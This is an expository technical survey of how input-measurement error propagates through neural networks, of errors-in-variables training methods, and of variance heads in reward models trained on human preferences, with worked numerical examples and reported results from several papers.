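Suppose the output rises by 2 per unit of the first input and falls by 1 per unit of the second, and both inputs have an error variance of 0.1. Independent errors give an output variance of 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the errors have a covariance of 0.08, perhaps because both sensors drift with temperature, their effects on the output partly cancel and the variance is 0.18.

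Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* that computing the Jacobian takes about as much computation as running the network once per input or once per output, whichever is fewer. A network with a single output therefore needs about one extra run, however many inputs it has.

The rule ignores curvature. For f(x) = x² and normal input noise with standard deviation s, the exact variance is 4x²s² + 2s⁴, and the Taylor rule keeps only the first term. With s = 0.5, the results are:

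| Input | Taylor mean | Exact mean | Taylor variance | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.125 |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

The Taylor variance is 11% too low at x = 1, and at x = 0 the rule misses the variance entirely.

### Sampling

Monte Carlo sampling avoids this problem. The engineer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the mean and variance of the outputs. This works for any function and any noise distribution, but it is slow. If the outputs are roughly normal, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 14% with 100 copies and 1.4% with 10,000.

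The *unscented transform* replaces random copies with a few carefully chosen ones. For x² at x = 0, just three inputs (−0.87, 0 and 0.87) give the exact variance of 0.125 when weighted correctly. However, *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace* (2019) points out that the method needs 2d + 1 runs for d inputs, which is 1,569 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels.

### Layer by layer

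A third approach follows the mean and covariance through the network one layer at a time (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024, *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*). The method first computes how a layer's weighted sums change a mean μ and covariance Σ, which become exactly Wμ + b and WΣWᵀ, where W holds the weights and b the constants. It then applies the activation function, assuming that the incoming values are normally distributed.

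For example, the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. If the incoming value has mean 1 and variance 1, the output has mean 1.08 and variance 0.75. The Taylor rule gives 1 for both, because it doesn't account for the chance that noise pushes the value below zero.

Tracking the full covariance takes on the order of n³ operations for a layer of n units. Tracking only the variances takes much less computation, about twice that of a normal run, but it ignores the correlations between units. Suppose two units both copy the same noisy input, which has variance 1. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the noise cancels and the true variance is 0, whereas if it adds them the true variance is 4, but the variance-only method gives 2 in both cases.

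### How accurate are the shortcuts?

Wright and colleagues compared their full-covariance method with 75,000 random samples per case. In networks with random weights, the sampled variance was on average 0.7 to 1.6% higher than the calculated one. In a trained digit classifier, the difference was below 1%.

Linearization can also work well with large noise. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, tested it on networks with 31 noisy inputs and up to 20 layers, using a variant of ReLU. The estimated means and variances stayed close to the sampled ones, and the error seemed to shrink as they added layers, which they attribute to errors cancelling across layers. According to *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, however, errors in layer-by-layer methods build up with depth. The methods and networks differ,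 so depth alone is a poor guide to accuracy, and it is safer to compare an approximation with sampling on a few typical inputs.

Daruna, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs*, made such a comparison for a network that estimates a robot's movement from motion-sensor readings. The distance between each method's output covariance and the sampled one was 0.384 for the unscented transform, 0.033 for linearization and 0.004 for their own method, which combines linearization with several sampled inputs. The unscented transform probably did badly because its usual form evaluates the network at points about √d standard deviations from the reading, where d is the number of inputs. With 1,500 inputs, that is about 39 standard deviations, far outside the range of realistic readings.

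When the output isn't normally distributed, a variance may be too crude a summary. Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, propagate a mixture of normal distributions instead. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, calculate upper and lower bounds on the whole output distribution.

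The comparisons by Wright, Diamzon and Daruna all use samples from the same network as their reference values. They test whether the propagation is calculated accurately, but not whether the resulting intervals contain the real targets.

Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested their method against real targets. They propagated camera noise through a network that predicts steering angles, repeated this over 20 dropout passes, and added the average propagated variance to the variance of the 20 means to get the total variance. Their NLL was worse than that of a network with a variance head (−1.0 against −1.1), but their root-mean-square error was lower (0.09 against 0.11). On a second task, predicting how objects in a video will move, their method had the better NLL (4.07 against 5.28).

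These scores don't show that the propagated part was right. Loquercio and colleagues chose the dropout rate that minimized the NLL on labelled data, so the dropout term could compensate for errors from any source, including output noise, which their formula omits.

### Input, data and model uncertainty together

Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024), in *Unified Uncertainties*, combine propagation with an ensemble or repeated dropout passes. For regression, they also use a variance head, whose average output is the aleatoric part. The other two parts are

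input part = Var[μˢ] and epistemic part = E[σ²ˢ]

where μˢ and σ²ˢ are the means and variances that come out of the propagation step. With sampling, each noisy copy of the input goes through all the networks, so μˢ is their average prediction for one copy and σ²ˢ is their disagreement about it. With 100 copies and 20 dropout passes, this takes 2,000 runs. The Taylor rule needs only the 20 passes and their Jacobians.

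They tested both versions on the two interlocking half-moons. They trained classifiers on points with input noise of standard deviation 0.1, then raised the noise to 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They expected the input part of the uncertainty to rise most, the epistemic part to rise less and the aleatoric part to stay about the same.

With sampling, the input part of the uncertainty rose, but the boundary between the two classes became grainy and lost its shape. With the Taylor rule, the boundary stayed clear, but the input part hardly changed and the epistemic part rose instead. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues call the Taylor rule's main drawback that its input part doesn't rise when input uncertainty does. A regression test on x·sin(x) gave the same pattern.

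The boundary is steadier under the Taylor rule because the rule's mean is the network's output for the reading itself, so more noise cannot move the boundary. That doesn't make it more accurate. The half-moons have a radius of 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes many readings ambiguous, and the average prediction should change. The boundary under sampling is probably grainy because too few samples were used, since the exact average over normal noise varies smoothly.

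The formulas may also explain the missing rise. With the Taylor rule, each network gives one mean and one propagated variance. If Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues applied their formulas as written, the disagreement between the networks became the "input" part and the average propagated variance became the "epistemic" part. Suppose the means of five networks have a variance of 0.02, every network has a slope of 2, and the input noise has a variance of 0.25. The two versions then give:

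| Version | Input part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Taylor rule | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Doubling the noise variance would raise the second row's epistemic part to 2.0 and leave its input part at 0.02, which matches the pattern in their plots. Loquercio and colleagues use the same two terms but swap their labels.

### Does propagated noise become epistemic?

Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues conclude that aleatoric noise in the input becomes epistemic uncertainty in the output. They argue that this happens because the noise reaches the output through the model's equations and they combine it with a method for estimating epistemic uncertainty. Their plots don't support this conclusion if the labels are swapped.

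The definition of epistemic uncertainty doesn't support it either. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) linearizes a network in its inputs and its weights together. If the input errors are independent of the uncertainty about the weights, the output variance is the sum of two terms:

J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ

Here x stands for the inputs and θ for the weights. More training data shrinks the second term but not the first. Loquercio and Daruna both treat propagated noise as aleatoric, and in 2025 Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich themselves used "input uncertainty" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty.

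A better argument for calling it epistemic is that the true input is fixed but unknown, and averaging four independent readings would cut the noise variance to a quarter. But this is uncertainty about one input, not about which model is right. An engineer who saw it labelled "epistemic" might collect more training data, when a better sensor or a second reading would help instead.

Input noise can also increase uncertainty about the model. Loquercio and colleagues note that this happens particularly when the training data did not contain such noise. For example, if a linear model's slope has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, input noise with variance 1 raises the average variance between plausible models' predictions by 0.1² × 1 = 0.01. The noise itself adds 2² × 1 = 4 to the output variance.

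### Double counting

Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues add the aleatoric, epistemic and input parts to get the total uncertainty. This sum counts the input noise twice if the network was trained on equally noisy inputs, because the variance head already includes the average effect of that noise.

In the running example with noisy inputs, the variance head already outputs the correct variance, 2.25. Propagating the input noise through the learned slope of 1 adds 1² × 1 = 1. This raises the variance to 3.25, so the 95% interval contains about 98% of the targets.

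The propagated variance of 1 is how much the network's predictions would vary if somebody measured the same object repeatedly.

Double counting was a minor problem in the half-moon tests. The training noise had a variance of 0.01, which is 16% of the input variance in the mildest test and 1% in the harshest. In the regression test, the training inputs were exact, so no double counting occurred.

### When propagation is valid

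How much to add depends on the difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. For a straight line with independent errors, the average squared error rises by the squared learned slope times the *increase* in input noise variance. The running example gives these totals:

| Input noise variance in training | Input noise variance in use | Learned slope | Variance head | Variance to add | Total |
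|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 5.25 |

In the last row, which is the earlier case of a worse sensor, adding 3 raises coverage from 80% to 95% but does not make the predictions more accurate. For a curved function, the engineer must also either have noise small enough for the Taylor rule or use sampling.

These totals are right on average, but not necessarily at each reading. In the first row, the network predicts 6 for a reading of 3, with an interval from 1.96 to 10.04. Because true inputs near zero are more common, the targets for that reading average only 3, and the interval contains about 76% of them. When cases are grouped by true input, coverage is 95% in every group, including the rare ones, so this network is a reasonable choice for somebody who cares most about unusual cases.

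Propagation treats the true input as scattered around the reading. This is correct for Berkson error, where sampling gives the right mean and variance even for a curved function. With classical error, which is more typical of sensors, sampling can make the prediction worse. For example, if a network squares its input, the true input is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the outputs average 1.25 instead of 1. Sampling adds the noise a second time and raises the average to 1.5.

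An engineer who also knows how the true inputs are distributed can correct for this by propagating the distribution of true inputs given the reading. In the running example, that distribution has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5 for a reading of 3. Passing it through a network that learned the true line gives the correct mean, 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the correct variance, 4 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25. The network must still have learned from exact inputs, unless its training method treats the true inputs as unknown.

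## Can a network be trained to allow for errors in its inputs?

Yes, but an engineer usually has to specify how much error to allow for, because the training data rarely show it. Most methods start from an *errors-in-variables model*, which keeps the equations z = x + d and y = f(x) + e but treats the true input x as an unknown to be inferred. As before, the input error d has variance s² and the output error e has variance σ². The network has to learn f from examples that contain only z and y.

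### The straight-line case

Deming regression, which dates from 1943, solves this problem for a straight line. It estimates the slope b together with a true input x̂ for every example, and chooses them all to minimize

Σ (z − x̂)²/s² + Σ (y − b·x̂)²/σ²

The first sum grows as the estimated inputs move away from the readings, and the second grows as the line's predictions move away from the targets. For a given slope b, the best estimate x̂ is a weighted average of the reading z and y/b, the input at which the line would give the target y. Ting derives weights of r/(r + b²) for the reading and b²/(r + b²) for y/b, where r = σ²/s².

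In the running example with noisy inputs, r is 0.25 and the true slope is 2, so the reading gets 6% of the weight and the target 94%. A reading of 2 and a target of 1 give an estimated input of 0.59. The target gets more weight because a typical output error of 0.5 shifts the implied input by only 0.25, while a typical reading error is 1.

The slope also has an exact formula:

b = [V_y − r·V_z + √((V_y − r·V_z)² + 4r·C²)] / (2C)

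V_y and V_z are the variances of the targets and the readings, and C is their covariance. In the running example these are 4.25, 2 and 2, so the slope is (3.75 + 4.25)/4 = 2, which is correct.

The formula needs only the ratio r of the two noise variances, but that ratio has to be about right. An engineer who assumed equal noise in inputs and outputs would get a slope of 1.71. Using a very large r treats the readings as exact and gives the least-squares slope of 1.

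### Averaging over possible true inputs

Bayesian methods average over the plausible true inputs instead of choosing one for each example. Gruber and colleagues trace the idea in neural networks to a 1999 paper by Wright (a different Wright from the one behind the 2024 covariance method). That paper treats the noiseless input as a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model includes but nobody observes.

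Martin and Elster applied the idea to networks trained with dropout. For each training example, their program takes these steps:

1. Draw five candidate true inputs, given the reading and the assumed input noise.
2. Pass all five through the network, with the same units switched off.
3. Calculate the density of the target for each candidate and average the five densities.
4. Use the negative logarithm of this average as the loss.

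Because the averaging comes before the logarithm, the loss is low if even one candidate fits the target well. Error in the reading can therefore account for part of the scatter that an ordinary network would treat as output noise. Training took about twice as long with five candidates per example.

The loss probably explains why the input noise tended to vanish when the network was free to learn it. An average of five random densities is a noisy estimate of the true average, so its logarithm is too low on average. This makes the loss slightly too high whenever the candidates differ, and shrinking the input noise removes this penalty. The network can then fit the scatter as output noise instead.

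To prevent this, Martin and Elster fixed the ratio δ = σ_x/σ_y, where σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the input and output noise. The network learned σ_y, and σ_x was calculated as δσ_y. In their main test, they trained the network for 300 passes through the data without input noise, then raised δ to its final value over 20 passes.

To make a prediction, the program draws candidate values for the true input behind the new reading and passes them through several randomly thinned copies of the network. The average output is the prediction, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty about f(x), which excludes output noise. Differences between candidates contribute the aleatoric part of this uncertainty, and differences between copies contribute the epistemic part.

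The main test used a "Mexican hat", a curve with a central peak and a dip on either side:

f(x) = (1 − (4x)²)·exp(−½(4x)²)

Martin and Elster drew 300 true inputs evenly between −1 and 1 and added output noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. They also tested a function of five inputs, a random polynomial multiplied by an oscillating factor, with 100,000 training points. The table compares networks trained with the errors-in-variables model to ordinary dropout networks. Coverage is how often the 95% intervals contain f(x), and error is the root-mean-square difference between the predictions and the noisy targets.

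| Test | Input noise | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, errors-in-variables | Error, ordinary | Error, errors-in-variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Mexican hat | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mexican hat | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Five inputs | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
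| Five inputs | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Coverage improved in every case, with little or no loss of accuracy. Even small input errors matter where the curve is steep. The Mexican hat has a slope of about 5.5 at its steepest points, so an input error of 0.07 changes f(x) there by about 0.39, which is more than the output noise. Coverage was still too low at the peak of the curve, which neither network reproduced correctly, and for five inputs at the highest noise level.

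The ordinary intervals reflected only the disagreement between dropout passes, so they left out input noise. Propagating the known input noise through an ordinary network after training would probably give part of the same improvement. Comparing the two methods would show how much the special training adds.

The ratio δ was also easier to choose here than in practice, because the researchers had added the noise themselves. They set it slightly below the true ratio because the learned σ_y also includes the model's own error. On real data about Portuguese wines, they compared test errors for several ratios. A clear rise in error can rule out a ratio that is too large, but the comparison doesn't identify the right one. They also could not measure coverage on the wine data, because the true values were unknown.

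The method also depends on how the true inputs are distributed. On the Mexican hat, they were spread evenly over a range much wider than the noise, so a reading was about as likely to be too high as too low, and candidates centred on it were about right. In the running example, the true inputs cluster around zero, and those that produce a reading z centre on z/2. Candidates centred on z would leave the learned slope at 1. This mistake would be hard to detect from the intervals, because with the correct noise ratio they would still contain f(x) about 94% of the time.

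For images, a simple formula can't describe the distribution of true inputs. *Deep Errors-in-Variables Using a Diffusion Model* (Faller, Martin and Elster, 2025) generates candidate true images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into realistic clean ones. The paper reports that training the diffusion model on a different, clean dataset can be enough to improve the classification of noisy images.

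### One estimated input per training example

Ting's LatentNN extends Deming regression to neural networks. It replaces the line b·x̂ with a network f(x̂) and minimizes the same two sums:

Σ (y − f(x̂))²/σ² + Σ (z − x̂)²/s²

The problem has no exact solution, so the program stores an adjustable estimate of the true input, x̂, for every training reading and trains these estimates together with the network's weights. Each x̂ starts at its reading. Weight decay keeps the network from fitting a complicated function with estimated inputs that have moved to suit it.

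A new reading z has no target, so only the second sum remains, and it is smallest when x̂ equals z. The network therefore predicts f(z). The correction changes the learned function but doesn't remove errors from new inputs.

Ting again measured the slope of the predictions against noise-free values of y. The results below include the earlier tests with simulated star spectra and with several inputs that all depend on one hidden quantity. The values are approximate.

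| Inputs | Noise | Slope, ordinary network | Slope, LatentNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Equal to the spread | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Three related | Equal to the spread | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Three related | Half the spread | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ten related | Equal to the spread | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Three wavelengths | 10% brightness error | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ten wavelengths | 10% brightness error | 0.5 | At least 0.95 |

LatentNN also removed almost all the bias for the curve y = x³ with noise at half the spread, where the ordinary network's slope was about 0.65. Correcting the bias was harder with three inputs than with one, because each example had more unknown values to estimate, and harder than with ten, because three inputs provided too little overlapping information. Results also varied more between runs when noise was high. With one input, the standard deviation of the slope grew from about 0.01 when the noise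 was a tenth of the spread to 0.09 when the noise equaled the spread. Ting considers the method most effective when the noise is less than roughly half the range of the data.

The method had an advantage in these tests because Ting chose the amount of weight decay that gave the highest slope on validation data, which requires noise-free targets that real datasets rarely contain. The choice mattered little in the simplest case, where the slope stayed between 0.94 and 0.98 as the weight decay changed a thousandfold. The spectra were also simulated, so the method's performance on real surveys is not yet known.

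Storage is manageable for moderate datasets. For 50,000 stars with 100 wavelengths each, LatentNN adds 5 million adjustable values, or about 20 megabytes.

The noise sizes σ² and s² must be supplied from outside, not learned during training. If s² is too small, the correction is too weak, and if it is too large, the correction can overshoot. Learning σ² with a variance head would fail because the program could move each x̂ until f(x̂) matched its target exactly, while adding only a limited amount to the second sum. With no errors left, the predicted variance would shrink toward zero. Learning s² freely fails in the same way, because the program can set every x̂ equal to its reading and shrink s² toward zero.

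Ting suggests adding adjustable noise terms when the stated noise sizes are uncertain. If these terms can only increase the stated variances, they prevent the collapse, but they could compensate only for stated sizes that are too small, not for ones that are too large.

### Learning to denoise across many tasks

*DnNP* accounts for input noise in a *neural process*, a network trained on many small, related tasks. In each task, the network uses a few known points to predict others. A denoising network first turns each reading into a distribution of possible true inputs. The model samples one and passes it to the rest of the network, during training and use. The loss rewards accurate predictions and penalizes sampled inputs that are implausible given the reading, the known noise or the assumed distribution of true inputs.

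The method was not very sensitive to the assumed noise size. On simulated curves with input noise of 0.3, assumed values from half to twice the true size gave root-mean-square errors between 0.363 and 0.406. The method could also learn the noise size, with a slight upward bias. In Martin and Elster's networks, by contrast, the learned noise size shrank toward zero, perhaps because one dataset contains less information about misplaced points than 10,000 related curves do.

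In a test on real data, the network used readings from 34 sensors to estimate fine-particle pollution at new locations in Brookline, Massachusetts. The level of input noise was taken from the manufacturer's specifications for temperature and humidity. With position and humidity as inputs, the error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.457 to 0.320, and the negative log-likelihood fell from 1.10 to 0.30.

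Allowing for input noise probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. The noise in the temperature and humidity readings was the same in training and testing, so an ideal ordinary network would learn the same mean predictions. The denoiser's corrections were also small compared with the assumed noise.

A test on handwritten digits gives another reason for doubt. The networks had to complete an image from 100 pixels whose positions were slightly wrong. When the average shift was 0.02 pixels, the digits produced by an ordinary neural process were classified correctly 21% of the time. The figure was 66% for the denoising version and 71% for an ordinary neural process trained on exact positions. Such a small shift should hardly matter, so the network that scored 21% probably trained badly for some other reason.

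### Networks with a random hidden input

Depeweg and colleagues use a network that looks similar but answers a different question:

y = f(x, h; W) + e

Here x is the recorded input, W is the network's weights, and h is a random hidden input that is normally distributed and independent of x. The hidden input can represent something nobody measured. For example, a patient's response to a treatment may depend on recorded body weight and unrecorded stress. To predict a new case, the program draws many values of h from its assumed distribution and collects the outputs.

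Because h passes through the network, the predicted distribution can take shapes that a mean and a variance can't describe. In one test, the target followed either 10·sin(x) or 10·cos(x), with equal probability, and the network learned both curves.

This does not correct for attenuation, which comes from classical error. If h acts as an error added to x, it is a Berkson error because it is independent of the recorded input.

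Training such networks is also difficult. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the most probable combination of weights and hidden inputs can be wrong even with unlimited data. Their simplest example is a single unit that, for positive values, outputs W·(x + h). For any nonzero constant C, these replacements leave every training output unchanged:

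W → W/C and h → (C − 1)·x + C·h

Suppose W is 2, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and h has variance 0.25. With C = 0.8, the weight becomes 2.5. An example with x = 1 and h = 0.5 gets a new hidden input of 0.2, and the output is still 3.

The assumed distribution of the hidden input h gives higher probability to values near zero, and the replacement values reduce the average h² from 0.25 to 0.20. Every additional example strengthens the preference for the wrong weight, so no ordinary prior on the weights can prevent it. The replacement values also depend on x, although the model assumes they don't. For a new case, the program draws h independently of x, so the predictions have a slope of 2.5 instead of 2 and too much scatter.

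Statisticians call this difficulty the *incidental parameters problem*. Each new example adds an unknown, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the data. Even Deming regression has a mild form of the problem. In the running example, if the engineer knows only the noise ratio and estimates the noise size jointly with the true inputs, the output noise variance comes out at 0.125 instead of 0.25, however large the dataset. The slope is still correct because the readings keep the estimated inputs on the right scale, but the hidden inputs of Yacoby and colleagues have no such readings.

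The proof concerns only the most probable combination. Averaging correctly over all hidden inputs might still give good predictions, but exact averaging is impractical for large networks. Yacoby and colleagues found that a common approximation tends to land near the wrong solution. Their remedy forces the hidden inputs to stay independent of x during training, and they report better predictions on simulated and real data. Depeweg and colleagues found that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the approximation. One setting gave results close to those of a slow but accurate sampling method, while two others did not.

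### What each method needs to know

| Method | Information from outside | Output for a new reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-headed network | None about the noise | Mean and variance of y |
| Deming regression | Ratio of the noise variances | The line at the reading |
| Sampled true inputs (Martin and Elster) | Noise ratio and distribution of true inputs | Average and spread of f(x) |
| LatentNN | Both noise sizes | f at the reading, without a variance |
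| Denoising neural process | Input noise size, distribution of true inputs and many related tasks | Distribution of y |
| Random hidden input | Distribution of the hidden input | Distribution of y |

LatentNN needs slightly less information about the noise than the table suggests. If the input noise and the output noise each have constant variance, only the ratio of the two variances matters, as in Deming regression. Doubling both variances halves the loss and leaves the best solution unchanged, provided the weight decay is halved too.

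*Identifiable Causal Inference with Noisy Treatment and No Side Information* (2023) tries to do without such information when estimating the effect of a treatment measured with error. It uses a deep latent-variable model and assumes that the errors are additive and average zero. This may work when the relation is curved or the variables are not normal, but in the running example no method can estimate the effect without that information.

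### When correcting the mean is the wrong aim

A corrected function can make predictions worse. In the running example, LatentNN should learn f(x) = 2x and predict 2z for a new reading. The prediction error is then e − 2d, which has a variance of 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. This equals the variance of the targets, so the corrected network does no better than always predicting 0. The ordinary network predicts z, with an error variance of 2.25.

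Ting's measure doesn't show this loss, because a slope of 1 means only that the predictions are right on average for each true input. When the true input is 2, the corrected network's predictions average 4, which is correct. But when the *reading* is 2, the network predicts 4 while the targets average only 2.

The equations in *DnNP* also imply that an ordinary two-headed network already learns the best mean and variance for each reading when future inputs are as noisy as the training inputs and come from the same population. An engineer who only needs forecasts under these conditions has no reason to correct the mean for input errors.

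Correcting for input noise becomes useful when the noise changes between training and use. The table shows root-mean-square errors for networks trained with an input noise of 1 and then used with different sensors. The last column gives the errors for predictions that combine the corrected function with the distribution of true inputs given the new reading.

| Input noise in use (standard deviation) | Ordinary network | Corrected function at the reading | Corrected function averaged over true inputs |
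|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 1.86 |

Evaluating the corrected function at the reading predicts better than the ordinary network only if the new sensor's noise is below about 0.58. Averaging the function over the possible true inputs is at least as good as either for every sensor. With a sensor noise of 0.5, the engineer would predict 1.6z with a variance of 1.05, without retraining the network. The averaging requires knowing the new sensor's noise and how the true inputs are distributed where the network is used.

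The corrected function is also the right choice for questions about f itself, such as how much the target would change if someone raised the true input by 1.

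## What does a variance head measure in a reward model trained on human preferences?

Some engineers also use variance heads in *reward models*, which are networks that score the answers of an AI system such as a chatbot. The training data for these models contain no numerical targets, and therefore no squared errors to learn from. Instead, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns scores that explain their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

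Most reward models give each answer a single score r. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% probability. But a single score can't distinguish an answer that everybody finds mediocre from one that half the people love and half dislike. A variance head is meant to capture this difference.

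### From two distributions to one choice

Suppose an answer's value varies from one judgment to the next and follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The person chooses whichever answer has the higher value at that moment. If the two values are independent, their difference is also normal, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) credits this model to Thurstone, who published it in 1927. With a difference in means of 1 and both variances equal to 1, the probability is Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. If both variances rise to 4, it falls to 0.64. Training again minimizes the negative log-likelihood, here of the recorded choices.

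A choice between two answers carries much less information than a numerical target. If the answers have equal means, each is chosen with 50% probability whatever the variances are, so the comparison gives no information about the variances. Even when the means differ, the variances affect the probability only through their sum, so variances of 1 and 1 fit as well as 0 and 2. Separating them requires comparisons with other answers. Counting equations and unknowns shows that each prompt needs at least four answers, each compared many times with all the others. Preference datasets often have only two answers per prompt, so the network has to rely on similarities between different prompts.

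Errors in the means also affect the variances. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* that, for a closely related loss, training lowers the variance when the chosen answer has the higher mean and raises it when the rejected answer does. A network that has memorized all the choices can therefore shrink its variances, as in regression, and one that often ranks answers wrongly can inflate them.

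### A variance without units

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a choice probability of 0.76, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. A variance of 100 can therefore be judged large or small only relative to the spread of the means.

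This also means the head can learn that some answers get noisier judgments than others, but not how noisy the judgments are in absolute terms. If all judgments became twice as noisy, the choices would look exactly as if the answers differed half as much in quality.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per answer, one recording whether the answer's value exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of judgments place an answer above 0 but only 16% place it above 2. The mean and standard deviation must then both be 1. If the shares were 97.7% and 2.3%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 0.5.

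In their experiments, the variance head made little difference to accuracy without the threshold labels. On the RewardBench test, a model trained on the MultiPref dataset chose the right answer 73.2% of the time with a variance head and 71.7% with a single score. On another dataset, accuracy was 78.7% with a variance head and 79.4% with a single score. With the threshold labels, accuracy rose to 78.4–82.1% on the first dataset and 79.9–83.8% on the second.

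However, the threshold labels came from other AI models, which scored each answer. None of the competing reward models received this extra information, so it may explain much of the gain. Using AI labels also changes what the variance means. The proof assumes that the threshold labels and the human choices reflect the same varying judgments, but one AI model's score doesn't show how much people disagree.

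### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a variance head to look for *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the network's input. It can be a fact about the annotator (the person choosing), such as income, or the instructions they received. The missing information looks like noise, as the unrecorded temperature did in the earlier regression example.

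Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose this information is worth −1 to the 80% of students who don't need it and +10 to the other 20%, while other content is worth 0 to everyone. The grant information has an average value of 1.2 but is chosen only 20% of the time, so a single-score model ranks it below the other content. A variance head doesn't correct this, because a normal distribution with a mean above 0 would imply that the information is chosen more than half the time. They prove that in general no method can recover the ranking by average value from choices alone.

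Two models were tested on human comparisons of chatbot answers. One outputs a mean and a variance, while the other, a *categorical* model, assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced values, so it can represent a distribution with two peaks. Some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was more harmless, but the models' inputs didn't include which instruction applied.

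The prompts revealed the instruction, though, because most of the harmlessness comparisons started from prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. This properly hid the context but made the test partly artificial.

To measure hidden context across a dataset, they calculated

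r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

This is a ratio, so the arbitrary scale cancels. A low value means that the answers themselves explain little of the variation in judgments.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

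Both models detected the mixture, but a single value of r² is hard to interpret. The categorical model gives 0.53 for data with one instruction, as does the mean-and-variance model for data with two. Careless labelling would also lower r². It is most useful for comparing datasets using the same kind of model.

### Using the variance cautiously

The researchers then scored each answer by its 1% quantile, the value its score falls below in only 1% of judgments. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a safe answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a helpful but harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its quantile is −2.5, below the safe answer's −1.2.

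The test used 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. The last column shows how often the model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Model trained on the combined data | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
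| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model improved substantially. The mean-and-variance model beat the single score by only nine pairs out of 187, which could partly be chance, and it lost about two points of agreement on helpfulness. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, but its judgments of helpfulness were no better than guessing. The researchers tested only the scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

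The same caution would do harm in the college example. Students are divided over the grant information, so it should get a high variance, and scoring by a low quantile would lower its score even further. Whether it makes sense to penalize variance depends on why the judgments vary.

### Disagreement, carelessness or ignorance?

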